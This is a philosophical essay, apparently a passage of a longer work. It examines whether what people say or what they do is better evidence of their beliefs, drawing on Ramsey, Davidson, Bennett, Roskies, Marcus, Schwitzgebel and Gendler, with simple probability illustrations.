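If she thought heads more likely, she would prefer the bet that gives her wine for heads. If she has no preference between the bets, she must think heads and tails equally likely, so her degree of belief in heads is 0.5.

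The observer can now use the coin to measure her desires. He gives the wine a value of 100 and the book a value of 0, so either bet is worth 50 to her. If she is indifferent between a radio and one of the bets, the radio is also worth 50. A bet that gives her the wine for heads and the radio for tails is then worth 75, and so is a lamp if she is indifferent between it and that bet.

Once he knows these values, he can measure her other beliefs. He offers her a bet that pays the wine if it rains tomorrow and the book if it does not. If her degree of belief in rain is *r*, the bet is worth 100*r* to her. If she is indifferent between the bet and the lamp, which is worth 75 to her, then 100*r* = 75 and *r* is 0.75. He has learned that she thinks rain fairly likely without asking her about the weather or assuming at the start how much she likes lamps.

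The method works only if her preferences are consistent. If she prefers the wine to the lamp, the lamp to the radio and the radio to the wine, no values for the prizes fit her choices. Each prize must also be worth the same to her whether or not it rains, and she must understand the bets as the observer does.

### How charity separates belief from meaning

Davidson compares the interpreter's problem with Ramsey's. An agent's preferences depend on her beliefs and desires, and the sentences a speaker holds true depend on her beliefs and on what she means by those sentences. In both cases an observer needs to hold one factor fixed to study the other. Ramsey does this with a bet on an event that the agent thinks is as likely as not. Davidson does it with the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter should read a speaker as mostly right and mostly consistent.

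A visitor who knows no Hungarian notices that the Hungarian shopkeeper from the earlier example accepts the sentence "Esik" on some days and rejects it on others. She records the circumstances each time and finds that he accepts it when rain is falling near the shop and rejects it when the weather is dry. If he is usually right about the weather, "Esik" probably means that it is raining. One morning he accepts it under a clear sky, and the visitor sees that a neighbour's hose is wetting the window. She now has good reason to think that he has made a mistake, and does not need to change her view of what "Esik" means.

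This works best for sentences that are true at some times and places and false at others. Bennett points out that a visitor could not learn the meaning of "It rains somewhere at some time" this way, because that sentence is true whenever anyone utters it. She would first have to learn the meanings of its parts from other sentences. Davidson therefore wants a single theory that covers all of a speaker's sentences and shows how the meaning of each depends on its words and structure.

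Charity allows the visitor to disagree with the shopkeeper about some things. Davidson prefers to say that she should look for the best agreement, which is not always the most agreement. An interpretation may be acceptable even if it has the two disagree about a difficult theory. It is harder to accept an interpretation on which the shopkeeper is often wrong about what is in front of him, and harder still if he is often wrong about how things look to him.

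Davidson's reason for charity is that people cannot have beliefs about something unless they have many true beliefs about it. His example is the ancient people who supposedly believed that the Earth was flat. If they did not think of the Earth as a large, cool, solid body that circles a hot star, he asks, is it clear that they were thinking about the Earth at all? On this view, an interpreter who attributes too many errors to a speaker no longer has a good reason to say what those errors are about.

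### Doubts about charity

Bennett accepts that an interpreter should begin by assuming that a speaker is right, because she cannot explain the speaker's errors until she knows more about him. But Bennett regards this as a convenient way to start, and thinks other ways are possible. He thinks we can make sense of a creature whose senses and intellect are so poor that most of its beliefs are false, even about obvious things. He also suspects that Davidson, in his remarks about the Earth, assumes that people can think about a thing only through true descriptions of it, an assumption Bennett rejects.

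Davidson also argues for charity by imagining an interpreter who knows everything. If interpreters must agree with most of what a speaker believes to understand him, this interpreter must too, so most of what the speaker believes must be true. Bennett replies that the example makes the opposite conclusion more plausible, since an interpreter who knew everything could surely understand someone who was wrong about most things. If so, interpreters can understand a speaker without sharing most of his beliefs.

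A further objection is that the visitor needs to know that the shopkeeper holds "Esik" true before she knows what it means, and holding true, as Amoretti and colleagues note, is already an attitude with a semantic character. Davidson thinks an interpreter can identify this attitude before she knows what the sentence means. It is a single attitude that people can have towards any sentence, so she does not have to make fine distinctions between beliefs. She may also be able to see that someone intends to express a truth without knowing which truth it is.

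Bennett finds neither reason sufficient. The shopkeeper's nod might show that he thinks the sentence is true, but it might also show that he thinks it is probable or plausible, or that he would like it to be true. The visitor has to distinguish between these before she understands anything he says. Bennett also complains that Davidson relies on the complicated idea of intending to express a truth without explaining what it involves. Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig go further in *Donald Davidson: Meaning, Truth, Language, and Reality*, arguing that the project of radical interpretation fails, though they defend Davidson's use of theories of truth to explain meaning.

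Much of this criticism does not undermine the symmetry argument. The argument relies on the claim that an interpreter must make some assumptions about a speaker's beliefs, while the principle of charity specifies which ones. If that principle is wrong, it is harder to tell what a stranger believes from his words, which hardly gives speech an advantage over conduct.

Bennett's own proposal is more of a threat. Following Grice, he thinks an interpreter can first learn roughly what a creature believes and wants from its conduct, then use this to guess what some of its utterances mean. These guesses help her identify its beliefs more precisely, and she can keep improving both. Davidson objected that no one can identify a speaker's detailed intentions before interpreting his speech. Bennett answers that the interpreter does not need to identify them all before she starts.

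If Bennett is right, an observer could learn something about beliefs from conduct before she understood any speech, but she could not start with speech in the same way. This difference would favour conduct as evidence. She would still need assumptions about desire, however. If she saw an animal go behind a stone, she could infer that it believed there was food there only if she also assumed that it wanted food.

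### A numerical illustration

Simple probabilities show how much a listener can learn from a statement under different assumptions. The figures below are illustrative and do not measure how honest people are.

Suppose a listener has no idea whether a speaker believes that the gun is loaded, and so gives a probability of 0.5 to the speaker believing it. Sincere speakers say "The gun is loaded" if and only if they believe it, while insincere speakers say it whatever they believe. The listener thinks that 90% of speakers are sincere, and that whether they are sincere is independent of what they believe about the gun.

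Out of 1,000 such speakers, 500 have the belief, and all of them say the sentence. Of the 500 who lack it, only the insincere 10% say the sentence, which adds 50 and makes 550 in total. Hearing the sentence therefore raises the probability that the speaker has the belief from 0.5 to 500/550, or about 0.91. If only half of all speakers are sincere, 250 of those without the belief also say the sentence, and the probability rises only to 500/750, or about 0.67.

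He may also be unsure what the sentence means. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the speaker means something unrelated, such as that the glue gun has glue in it, and that speakers believe this unrelated thing half the time. In that case, her words give him no evidence about the revolver, and the probability stays at 0.5. With 90% sincerity, the overall probability is 0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.83.

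| Share of sincere speakers | Probability of belief if the meaning is certain | With a 20% chance of an unrelated meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Suppose that he sees a woman carrying an umbrella and wants to know whether she believes it will rain. He again starts with a probability of 0.5. He thinks that 90% of people want to stay dry but dislike carrying things, so they take an umbrella only if they expect rain. The other 10% like to carry one in any weather. The probability that she expects rain is then 0.91. If he thought that only half of people had the first set of desires, it would be 0.67.

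An unusual purpose in behaviour corresponds to an unusual meaning in speech. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the umbrella belongs to a friend and that the woman would take it to return it if she believed she would see him. Suppose also that, half the time, people in her position believe they will see the friend, that this belief is unrelated to the weather, and that some of them carry the umbrella regardless, as before. The figures are then 0.83 and 0.63 again.

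The results match because the assumptions match, so they do not show that speech and conduct are equally strong evidence. If 99% of speakers were sincere, a statement with a known meaning would raise the probability to 0.99. If only 60% of people left their umbrellas at home when they expected dry weather, seeing an umbrella would raise it only to 0.71. People who accept the symmetry argument can therefore still disagree about whether speech or conduct is usually better evidence of belief, depending on whether they think people are more predictable in what they assert or in what they carry.

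The figure also depends on what the listener thought beforehand. If he had good reason to think the gun was empty and that the woman knew it, he might have started at 0.1. With a 90% chance that she was sincere and no doubt about what she meant, her statement would then raise the probability only to about 0.53.

The example so far assumes that insincere speakers say the sentence whatever they believe. If they instead always say the opposite of what they believe, and half of all speakers are insincere, the statement leaves the listener's probability at 0.5, where it started. He therefore needs to know something about why people lie, as well as how common lying is.

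The sure-access view implies a probability of 1. In this example, speech gives that probability only if every speaker is sincere and the meaning is certain. Carrying an umbrella would also give a probability of 1 if everyone who carried one did so because they expected rain, so the certainty comes from the assumptions in both cases.

### Whether the argument is circular

If the man needs to know what the woman believes before he can learn anything about her beliefs from her words, it seems he can never begin. Her conduct does not help, since he also needs to know her beliefs and desires to learn anything from that. The argument would then imply that no one can find out what anyone else believes. People plainly do find this out, so something would have to be wrong with the argument.

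But he does not need to know the belief he is trying to discover. To conclude that the woman believes the gun is loaded, he relies on other beliefs and desires he attributes to her, such as a belief that he understands English and a wish that he not hurt himself. If she laughs, picks up the revolver and points it at her own foot, he will have to change his mind about something. Perhaps she was teasing him and thinks it is empty, or she was talking about the glue gun, or she wants to hurt herself. Each explanation has consequences for what else she would say and do, so he can look for the one that makes the most sense of all of it.

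Bennett quotes Davidson's description of beliefs and meanings as "interrelated constructs of a single theory". An interpreter works out beliefs, desires and meanings together, without having to establish any of them first, and tests them by how well they explain everything a person says and does. Ramsey's observer did not know in advance how likely the woman thought rain was or how much she wanted the lamp, but he worked out both from the pattern of her choices. Bennett's interpreter avoids the circle in a similar way, by starting with a rough idea of a creature's beliefs and improving it as she begins to understand its speech.

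Some combinations of attitudes fit an action much better than others. Davidson's example is a man who pulls on both ends of a piece of string. An observer can easily suppose that he wants to break it. The observer could also say that he is struggling against himself because he wants to move the string in two directions at once, but this explanation would need a great deal of support from the rest of his behaviour.

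Sometimes more than one combination fits everything the observer has seen. Davidson admits that even a generous sample of someone's actions may leave open too many explanations, and a single sentence leaves open more. A stranger who hears the woman say "The gun is loaded" can explain it in dozens of ways. Her husband, who has heard her talk about guns for twenty years and seen what she does with them, may be able to think of only one.

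## The view that speech has a special role without giving certainty

According to the special-role view, speech gives no certainty about what someone believes, but it helps us attribute beliefs in a way that other behaviour cannot. For example, a husband who has known his wife for twenty years relies on that acquaintance to interpret both what she says and what she does, but he may still learn things from her words that he could never learn by watching her.

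Davidson thought that observers can draw the finest distinctions between beliefs only if the believer speaks, and that speakers have an authority about their own beliefs that nobody else has. Neither claim conflicts with the symmetry argument, because a listener may need many assumptions about a speaker and still learn more from her sentence than from anything else she does.

### Fine distinctions between beliefs

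In "Thought and Talk", Davidson considers a dog that knows its master is at home, where the master is Mr Smith, the president of a bank. Does the dog know that Mr Smith is at home, or that the bank president is? Davidson thinks we have no real idea how to answer these questions, or even how to make sense of them. The dog's rush to the door fits every description of its master equally well.

With people, such questions often have clear answers. Walter Scott published his novel *Waverley* anonymously, so a reader in 1814 could believe that Scott was not the author of *Waverley* without doubting that Scott was Scott, even though "Scott" and "the author of *Waverley*" refer to the same man. We can distinguish desires and intentions just as finely. A man may intend to bite the apple in his hand without intending to bite the only apple with a worm in it, even if they are the same apple.

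Davidson thinks the logical structure of a thought is also much harder to identify without speech. An animal that avoids every stranger it meets may believe that all strangers are dangerous, or only that each one it meets is. It is even harder to see how a speechless creature could show that it hopes everyone is loved by someone. A person with this hope might be satisfied if each of us were loved by a different person, or might want one person to love us all, and can tell us which they mean.

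Experiments on choice still need language. Ramsey's observer can let the woman choose between bets without asking her to say anything, but he has to make her understand that one of them wins her a case of wine if it rains tomorrow. Davidson points out that this is difficult to do without words. A psychologist who doubts whether a subject has understood the instructions needs a theory of how the subject interprets them as well as a theory of how she chooses.

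### What Malcolm's dog believes

Davidson returns to these difficulties in "Rational Animals" with Malcolm's example of a dog that barks up an oak although the cat it was chasing has climbed a maple. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and Davidson asks whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, or up the tree the cat had climbed the last time the dog chased it.

One could reply that Malcolm's report only identifies the tree that the dog's belief is about, and leaves open how the dog thinks of it. Davidson answers that the dog must still think of the tree in some way, and doubts that the dog can think of anything as a tree. To do that, it would need many general beliefs, for example that trees grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. He does not insist on any particular list, but he thinks that without many such beliefs, nothing would make the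 dog's belief a belief about a tree.

This requirement may be too strict. The dog could sort things into those that cats climb and those they don't, and have a belief about the oak on that basis, though no English word matches its categories. We would then struggle to report the belief exactly, but that would be no reason to deny that the dog has one.

Davidson accepts that people successfully explain and predict what dogs do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, and that we have no better general method. But he thinks such an explanation can succeed and still be mistaken. Someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles might reasonably suppose that one wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes it can do so by turning left. A better-informed observer knows that the missile turns left because engineers who wanted to destroy aeroplanes designed it to. Davidson admits that dogs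 behave in far more varied ways than missiles, and that we often lack a better explanation of what they do. So to show that dogs have no beliefs, he needs to identify something that belief requires and only language can supply.

His remarks about the bank president do not do this, as he says himself. At most they show that a speechless creature's behaviour supports too many explanations equally well. This is a claim about evidence, so the dog could still have a definite belief that nobody can identify.

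### The argument from error

Davidson's stronger thesis is that a creature without language has no beliefs at all. It extends to all propositional attitudes, that is, to attitudes such as believing, hoping or fearing *that* something is so. He does not claim that thinking is silent speech, or that every thought has a sentence to express it. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs his main argument from the two essays as follows:

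1. A creature that has any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.
4. So a creature that has any propositional attitudes has language.

Davidson supports the second premise by arguing that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it might be false. He gives the example of a man who believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. A loud noise could startle the man even if he had no beliefs, but to be surprised that the coin is missing, he must come to believe that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson concludes that a creature that could never be surprised in this way would have no beliefs.

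Davidson supports the third premise by asking where anyone could get the idea of a false belief. In "Thought and Talk" he answers that people get it from interpreting one another. The visitor to Hungary needed this idea when the shopkeeper mistook water from a hose for rain. In "Rational Animals" Davidson adds an analogy. A man bolted to the ground could tell an object's direction but often not its distance. If he could move, he could work out the distance by sighting the object from two places. Davidson thinks that two creatures who respond to the same object, and talk to each other about it, similarly come to understand that it is there whatever either of them believes. He calls this triangulation, and admits that he does not know how to show that it is the only way to acquire the concept of objective truth.

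Malcolm held that a dog can think that the cat went up the oak, but that only a creature with language can be aware that it thinks so. Donald Weiss argued that this awareness doesn't require language either. He imagined Arthur, a superdog from another planet who hatches on Earth and grows up alone, without language. Arthur puts a strange metal in the fire and finds that he still cannot hammer it into shape. He paces about, sits motionless for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss takes this as strong evidence that Arthur has reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson objects that Weiss, in describing Arthur, assumes much of what he is trying to prove, but he agrees that if Arthur is surprised, Arthur has beliefs.

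### Evidence from infants and animals

Roskies treats Davidson's thesis as open to experimental test because psychologists can observe the effects of surprise. Karen Wynn (1992) put a toy behind a screen, and then a second one, as five-month-old infants watched. When she lowered the screen, infants looked longer if they saw one toy than if they saw two. Researchers have found similar results in monkeys. Roskies concludes that neither infants nor monkeys need language to be surprised, or to grasp in a basic way that the world can differ from how they took it to be.

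Davidson could reply that an infant who looks longer may only be startled. A burglar alarm also reacts when its readings differ from what its makers set as normal, but it doesn't believe that it was wrong. Looking times show that infants detect a mismatch, but not that they believe their earlier belief was false. However, if behaviour that looks like surprise is not enough to show beliefs about beliefs, Davidson needs another reason to think that believers must have them, and Roskies argues that a creature would have to be able to believe things before it could believe anything about its beliefs.

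The false-belief test is a more demanding test of whether someone has the concept of belief. A child watches a character put a toy in one place and leave, and someone else then moves it. The child passes if she expects the character to look in the old place. According to many psychologists, children first pass at about four. Two-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and hardly anyone doubts that they have beliefs. If this test measures the concept of belief, the second premise is false. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) used a nonverbal test and found signs that fifteen-month-olds already expect people to act on false beliefs. If they are right, the third premise is false instead. Roskies acknowledges that others may overturn their interpretation, and mentions unpublished work in which Susan Carey questions some of this evidence.

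Roskies also considers whether animals attribute states of mind to one another. Hare and colleagues (2000) found that subordinate chimpanzees approached food only if a dominant chimpanzee could not see it. This suggests that they distinguish between what others have and have not seen. By 2015, Roskies had found no compelling evidence that any animal attributes beliefs as such, and she allows that doing so might require language.

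In her view, Davidson's argument seems convincing because "the concept of belief" changes meaning between its two premises, and no single meaning makes both plausible. The premise that every believer has the concept is plausible if having it means only being able to notice that things are not as expected. The premise that the concept requires language is plausible if having it means understanding how a person can come to have a false picture of the world.

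*The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* makes the more general complaint that Davidson's confidence that interpretation is fundamental to the mind biases all of his work. That bias may help explain why he requires dogs to speak before he attributes beliefs to them, although, as Roskies points out, he would attribute beliefs to a person who happened to stay silent.

The experiments do not rule out Davidson's thesis, but he has not established it. He admits that he cannot prove the third premise, and the second is no more secure.

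### Whether the claim about evidence survives

The claim about evidence does not depend on the stronger thesis, because even if dogs have beliefs, it may be impossible to tell whether this dog thinks of its master as Mr Smith. Roskies objects to a different argument, which concludes that belief requires language because beliefs and sentences both have definite contents. She answers that something other than a public language, such as Fodor's internal language of thought, might also have definite contents, and she doubts that all our beliefs do. But even if the dog has a language of thought, an observer cannot hear it and has only the dog's behaviour to go on.

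Speech can help distinguish beliefs that lead to the same actions. Suppose a girl knows Mr Smith as a neighbour and has also seen the bank president, without realising that they are the same man. She has just caught sight of him through a window. An observer thinks it equally likely that she believes Mr Smith is at home and that she believes the bank president is. If she would wave just as often in either case, the probability of each belief stays at 0.5 however many times she waves. Then she says, "The bank president is at home." If she is nine times as likely to say this when she believes the bank president is at home, the probability of that belief rises to 0.9. If she often repeats phrases she doesn't understand, she might be only twice as likely to say it, and the probability would rise only to 0.67.

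The observer still relies on assumptions about what she means and why she is speaking, as the symmetry argument requires. Her sentence is useful because it fits one belief better than the other, while her waving fits both equally well.

Davidson's claim is too strong, however, if it means that conduct can never distinguish beliefs about the same thing. Lois Lane thinks that Superman is a hero and does not think that Clark Kent is, though they are the same man. If she runs past Clark Kent in an emergency to look for Superman, an observer can see the difference without hearing her speak. Conduct can distinguish two beliefs when they would lead a person to act differently, but some pairs of beliefs rarely do. It is hard to think of anything, besides what he said, that Galileo would have done differently if he had thought of the Earth as Davidson's birthplace.

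Speakers can also use distinctions that they do not fully grasp. The student who repeats her textbook's sentence about gauge fields may have no belief as precise as that sentence. Pierre's sentences are clear enough, but they do not settle what he believes about London.

### Why people have authority about their own beliefs

Listeners normally presume that a speaker is right about what she believes. Davidson asks why in "First Person Authority" (1984). A woman who says she believes Wagner died happy has usually not consulted any evidence about herself, and it would be odd to ask her for some. But the lack of evidence cannot be what gives her authority, because claims made without evidence are not generally more reliable than claims made with it. Appealing to introspection does not help Davidson either, since it leaves open why people should see into their own minds better than into other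 people's.

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle denied that self-knowledge differs in kind from knowledge of others. He thought that people learn about themselves as they learn about others, by noticing what they say and do, but have more opportunities to do so, just as a wife is less surprised by her husband's conversation than she was when they were engaged. Davidson agrees that self-knowledge does not depend on a special method, and he grants that people sometimes learn what they think in Ryle's way. His example is a little girl who was told to be sure of her meaning before she spoke and asked, "How can I know what I think till I see what I say?" But he thinks that people obviously have special authority about their own thoughts, and that this authority needs another explanation.

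A. J. Ayer compared a person reporting her own state of mind to an eyewitness, whose word we prefer to second-hand reports. Davidson replies that this does not explain why she is the only eyewitness. He adds that people stop believing an eyewitness who turns out to be short-sighted or prejudiced, but a person keeps her special claim to be right about her own attitudes even after others show that she was wrong about one.

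Richard Rorty imagines a history in which people at first attributed beliefs to themselves and to others on the basis of behaviour. They then noticed that they could report their own beliefs without observing themselves, and that these reports explained behaviour better, so they adopted a convention of giving such reports special weight. Davidson objects that Rorty gives no reason to think the two kinds of report are about the same thing. If people apply "believes" to others on evidence and to themselves without any, a sceptic may suspect that the word has two meanings. Davidson therefore looks for a difference between speakers and listeners that would exist whatever conventions people adopted.

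### Davidson's derivation

Davidson uses himself as the speaker, but the argument works for anyone:

1. A woman says, "Wagner died happy."
2. She and her listener both know that she holds this sentence true.
3. They both know that she knows what it means as she uses it.
4. Anyone who knows that she holds the sentence true, and knows what it means, knows what belief it expresses.
5. So she knows what she believes.
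6. The listener may not, because he can know that she understands the sentence without understanding it himself.

Before she worked out what "Esik" meant, the visitor to Hungary was in the listener's position. She could see that the shopkeeper accepted the sentence, and she did not doubt that he understood it, but she did not know what he believed.

Davidson still has to explain why we should presume that the woman knows what she means. A listener has to work out her meaning from clues, as with the yawl, and can always be mistaken. She cannot interpret herself in this way. If someone asks when her sentence is true, the best she can do is say that it is true if and only if Wagner died happy. The listener cannot assume that he would be right to give the same answer, because his word "happy" may not mean what hers does.

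Davidson imagines two people with unrelated languages who have to learn to communicate. One speaks and the other tries to understand. To be interpretable, the speaker must use her sounds consistently, in response to things she believes her listener can also perceive. If she does, her words generally mean what she intends, since there is no wider community whose language she could be misusing. Davidson concludes that anyone who interprets a speaker at all must presume that she usually knows what she means.

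The presumption allows for mistakes. The woman may have given her listener misleading clues, so that her words do not mean what she thinks they do. She may also be deceiving herself about her attitudes, like the woman who says she trusts her brother.

### Whether the derivation assumes what it should explain

Davidson grants at the start that the woman knows she holds "Wagner died happy" true. But anyone who understands a sentence and holds it true already has the belief it expresses, so this assumption includes most of the knowledge that the derivation was meant to explain. The original puzzle about belief also arises about holding a sentence true, because she seems to know without any evidence that she does, whereas the listener finds this out by considering her purposes and tone of voice.

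Davidson says that a speaker and her listener must know in different ways that she holds a sentence true, but that his explanation would be circular if it relied on this difference. He therefore assumes that both know it and shows that a difference between them remains. This explains why she would have an advantage even over a listener who knew every sentence she held true, but it does not explain how she knows which sentences those are.

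Knowing what she means also requires more than being able to repeat her own words. The physics student can say that her sentence about gauge fields is true if and only if gauge fields are as the sentence says. She will be right, but she may still not know what it would mean for gauge fields to be that way.

The best reply on Davidson's behalf extends his point about interpretation. The visitor's evidence is what the shopkeeper accepts and rejects. If he were generally wrong about which sentences he accepted, she could learn nothing from his nods and could not begin to interpret him. Davidson similarly holds in "Thought and Talk" that an interpreter can hardly ever tolerate disagreement with a speaker about certain of the speaker's own attitudes. This gives a listener good reason to presume that speakers know what they accept, but it does not explain how they know it. A defender could add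 that the woman normally decides whether she accepts "The gun is loaded" by thinking about the gun, and so needs no evidence about herself, but this does not follow from Davidson's derivation.

Other philosophers have attacked the assumption that speakers know what they mean. Hilary Putnam (1975) imagined a planet, Twin Earth, with a liquid that people cannot tell from water but that is a different substance. A woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth both say, "Here's a glass of water." Each refers to the liquid she grew up with, so they mean different things and have different beliefs, although neither can tell which meaning or belief is hers from anything she can notice. Putnam concluded that speakers do not in general fully know what determines the meanings of their words. Jerry Fodor agreed that people might not know their own beliefs if those beliefs depended on outside factors in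 this way.

Davidson accepts that outside causes help to determine what people think. In "Knowing One's Own Mind" he imagines lightning turning a dead tree into an exact replica of him, which greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. He holds that its sounds would at first mean nothing, because it had not learned them from dealing with the world. But he denies that the role of outside causes threatens first-person authority, which it would do only if thoughts were objects in front of the mind with no hidden features. The woman on Earth can know that she believes there is water in the glass without knowing the chemistry that distinguishes it from the liquid on Twin Earth. When she says "I believe that this is water", "water" means the same as when she says "This is water", so her report matches her belief. A listener who did not know which planet she came from would still not know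 which belief she was reporting.

### What the listener gains

In a normal conversation, a listener can be wrong about a speaker's belief because the speaker is insincere, because the listener has misunderstood her, or because she is mistaken about her own mind. First-person authority gives the listener a reason to worry less about the third possibility, but not about the other two. Davidson's derivation of this authority in fact depends on the possibility that a listener may misunderstand.

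The earlier revolver example can show roughly how much a speaker's knowledge of her own mind helps a listener. When 90% of speakers were sincere and the meaning was not in doubt, hearing "The gun is loaded" raised the probability that the speaker believed it from 0.5 to 0.91. If sincere speakers are wrong 5% of the time about whether they have the belief, the probability rises only to about 0.87. If only half of all speakers are sincere, the same error rate lowers the final probability from 0.67 to 0.65. A speaker's self-knowledge therefore helps a listener less when he has less trust in her honesty.

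Authority matters more when the woman and her brother disagree about what she believes. If both seem equally honest and clear, the listener should normally believe her, because her brother had to interpret her and may have misunderstood.

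## The view that actions reveal belief better than words

The brother has a better case if he can point to something his sister does. Suppose she says a footbridge over a ravine is safe but walks a mile out of her way every morning to avoid it. If he says she thinks it is dangerous, many listeners would now believe him rather than her. According to the action-first view, they would probably be right, because conduct is usually better evidence of belief than words when the two conflict.

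Some people hold that actions reveal belief better than words because they think believing something largely consists in acting on it, so that a person who never acts on what she says does not fully believe it. Others hold this view only because they think people's reports are often mistaken or insincere, which is compatible with any account of belief. The symmetry argument does not imply the view, since it leaves open whether speech or conduct is usually the stronger evidence.

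### Marcus on assent and action

The American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus held a view of the first kind. Her *Some Revisionary Proposals About Belief and Believing* (1991) starts from the common view that beliefs explain what people do only together with their desires, needs and circumstances. Wilkinson's *The Status of Delusion in the Light of Marcus's Revisionary Proposals* (2013) quotes her later definition, under which an agent believes something if, given her desires, other beliefs and surroundings, she will act as though it were true. Speaking is one way of acting, along with planning and betting, so assent to a sentence is one sign of belief among several, and Marcus writes that "sincere assenting might not be the privileged marker of believing".

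Her main reason is that animals have beliefs. She imagines a man and his dog stranded in a desert, both hurrying towards a mirage. If the man's behaviour shows that he is thirsty and believes there is something to drink, she sees no reason to deny the same of the dog. She agrees with Davidson that a belief is hard to describe precisely when the believer cannot confirm the description, but she does not think a creature needs language to have the belief. She also argues that if believing required putting something into words, people could not discover what they had believed all along and then report it.

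Marcus therefore rejects Kripke's disquotational principle, on which sincere, reflective assent is enough for belief. She even holds that nobody can believe something impossible. Lois Lane would sincerely say that Clark Kent is not Superman. But a man cannot fail to be himself, so on Marcus's view Lois only thinks she believes it, and her real mistake is about the two names. This view is hard to accept, and Lois's conduct does not obviously support it. When she runs past Clark Kent to look for Superman, she acts much as she would if they were two men.

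Wilkinson goes further than Marcus and says that physical actions are better evidence of belief than verbal ones. Someone who crosses a bridge may be killed if it is unsafe, while someone who only says it is safe risks nothing herself. He adds that a person can say one thing and do another, but cannot perform a single action whose success requires the bridge to be both safe and unsafe. The argument about risk is stronger, because conduct can be as inconsistent over time as words, for example if someone crosses the bridge on Monday and avoids it on Tuesday.

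Wilkinson applies the view to the Capgras delusion, in which a patient insists that an identical-looking impostor has replaced someone close to him. One patient, known as Fred, said this about his wife, Wilma. He once urged the supposed impostor to come with him to report Wilma's disappearance, but he was usually pleased to see her and treated her as he had treated Wilma when they were courting. A man who believed that his wife was missing would surely look for her, so Wilkinson doubts that patients like Fred believe what they say. He does not say this of every patient. In about 18% of cases, patients are violent towards the supposed impostor, and Wilkinson would count a patient who frantically called the police as a believer. He also recognises that his argument about Fred assumes that Fred wanted his wife back. If Fred had not loved her very much, he might have believed that she was gone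 and been content with the replacement.

### Schwitzgebel's cases

The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that when a person's words and conduct conflict, sometimes neither settles what the person believes. His paper *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010) describes people who sincerely affirm one thing but are disposed to act as though they thought the opposite. His main example is Juliet, an imaginary white philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence. She has concluded that all races are equally intelligent, and she defends this view sincerely and well. But when she looks at a new class, none of the Black students strike her as bright. She is more surprised when a Black student makes a good comment than when other students do, and her bias affects her grading. On a hiring committee, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a Black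 applicant is intelligent. She may know all this about herself and try to correct it.

His other examples do not involve prejudice. Kaipeng accepts the Stoics' arguments that death is not bad but trembles on the battlefield, and not only because he expects pain. Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He drives towards the bridge the next day and again the day after.

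Schwitzgebel concludes that Juliet is in between believing and not believing that the races are intellectually equal. He is a dispositionalist, and he points out that a person can have only some of the dispositions that make up a belief. He compares Juliet to his computer, which is reliable except just after he has printed something. He can call it stable if his son wants to play games on it, but he should say it isn't if a friend wants to print her dissertation. Similarly, someone predicting which side Juliet will take in a debate can say that she believes in equality, and a Black student warning another about her class can say that she does not. A careful description would include what she does in each kind of situation.

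Other philosophers give a definite answer. David Hunter holds that people can have beliefs they reject as false, which would mean that Juliet believes the races are unequal. Schwitzgebel would lean this way if he had to choose, because it fits more of her daily behaviour, but he objects that it leaves out her considered judgement and the position she would defend in an argument. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, argues that a person's confidence may change sharply with the context. Juliet would believe in equality during a debate and lose confidence in it when she faces her students. Schwitzgebel asks what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither the debate nor her students. She might also undervalue a Black student's essay on equality while sincerely agreeing with its conclusion, so the two attitudes do not simply alternate.

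Marley-Payne argues in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* that conflicts between what people say and what they do show that only one of belief's connections, to speech or to action, can be part of what belief is. He opposes the theories that choose speech.

Juliet's case also raises a difficulty about sincerity. If a sincere assertion requires belief in what the speaker asserts, and Juliet only partly believes in equality, she is not fully sincere when she argues for it. But she is not lying or hiding anything. Schwitzgebel suggests that sincerity might instead require only that the speaker judges her statement to be true at the time. Juliet's sincere statements would then show what she judges, but not what she believes. A defender of the sure-access view can keep the stricter definition, but a listener would then have to know how Juliet treats her students to tell whether she was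 sincere.

### Gendler's alternative

Tamar Szabó Gendler thinks that in many such cases people do believe what they say, and that another state of mind causes the conflicting behaviour. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler 2007) begins with a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim of the Grand Canyon. Visitors know it will hold them, or they would not step onto it, but some are terrified and cling to the sides. Gendler says they believe the walkway is safe but also have an "alief" that it is dangerous. In *Alief in Action (and Reaction)*, Gendler (2008) describes an alief as roughly an innate or habitual tendency to respond in a particular way to how something appears.

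Gendler gives several other examples. The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues gave participants a square piece of fudge, which they ate. The participants were then reluctant to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces, although they knew it was the same fudge. Gendler also once left her wallet at home and had to borrow cash from a friend at a conference. As she thanked him and explained that she did not have her wallet, she was searching her bag for it so that she could put the money away. She had not forgotten where it was, because she was thinking about its absence at that moment.

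If Gendler's account applies to Juliet, then Juliet believes that the races are equal, and her racist reactions come from aliefs. Gendler distinguishes the two states because beliefs change in response to evidence, whereas aliefs change as habits do. Schwitzgebel replies that habits often respond to evidence too. When he learned that "LOL" means "laughing out loud", not "lots of love", his spontaneous reactions to it changed. He also cites Ashby Plant and colleagues (2009), who claimed that implicit prejudice against Black people fell sharply as people saw more of Barack Obama's presidential campaign. By contrast, he suspects that many liberals would be very slow to give up their belief in racial equality even if good evidence against it appeared.

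Schwitzgebel agrees with Gendler about glass floors. Someone who trembles on one still reasons and plans as though it will hold, so her fear is a narrow exception to an otherwise consistent pattern. Juliet's exceptions are much broader, and include judgements about particular students and applicants. Gendler's examples also favour words less than they first seem to, because she says that the visitors' bets, inferences and overall behaviour show what they believe, as well as their answers to questions. Those who walk out over the canyon are acting on the belief that the glass will hold. A supporter of the action-first view can therefore agree with her about the walkway, and conclude that a flinch is usually weaker evidence of belief than a deliberate act.

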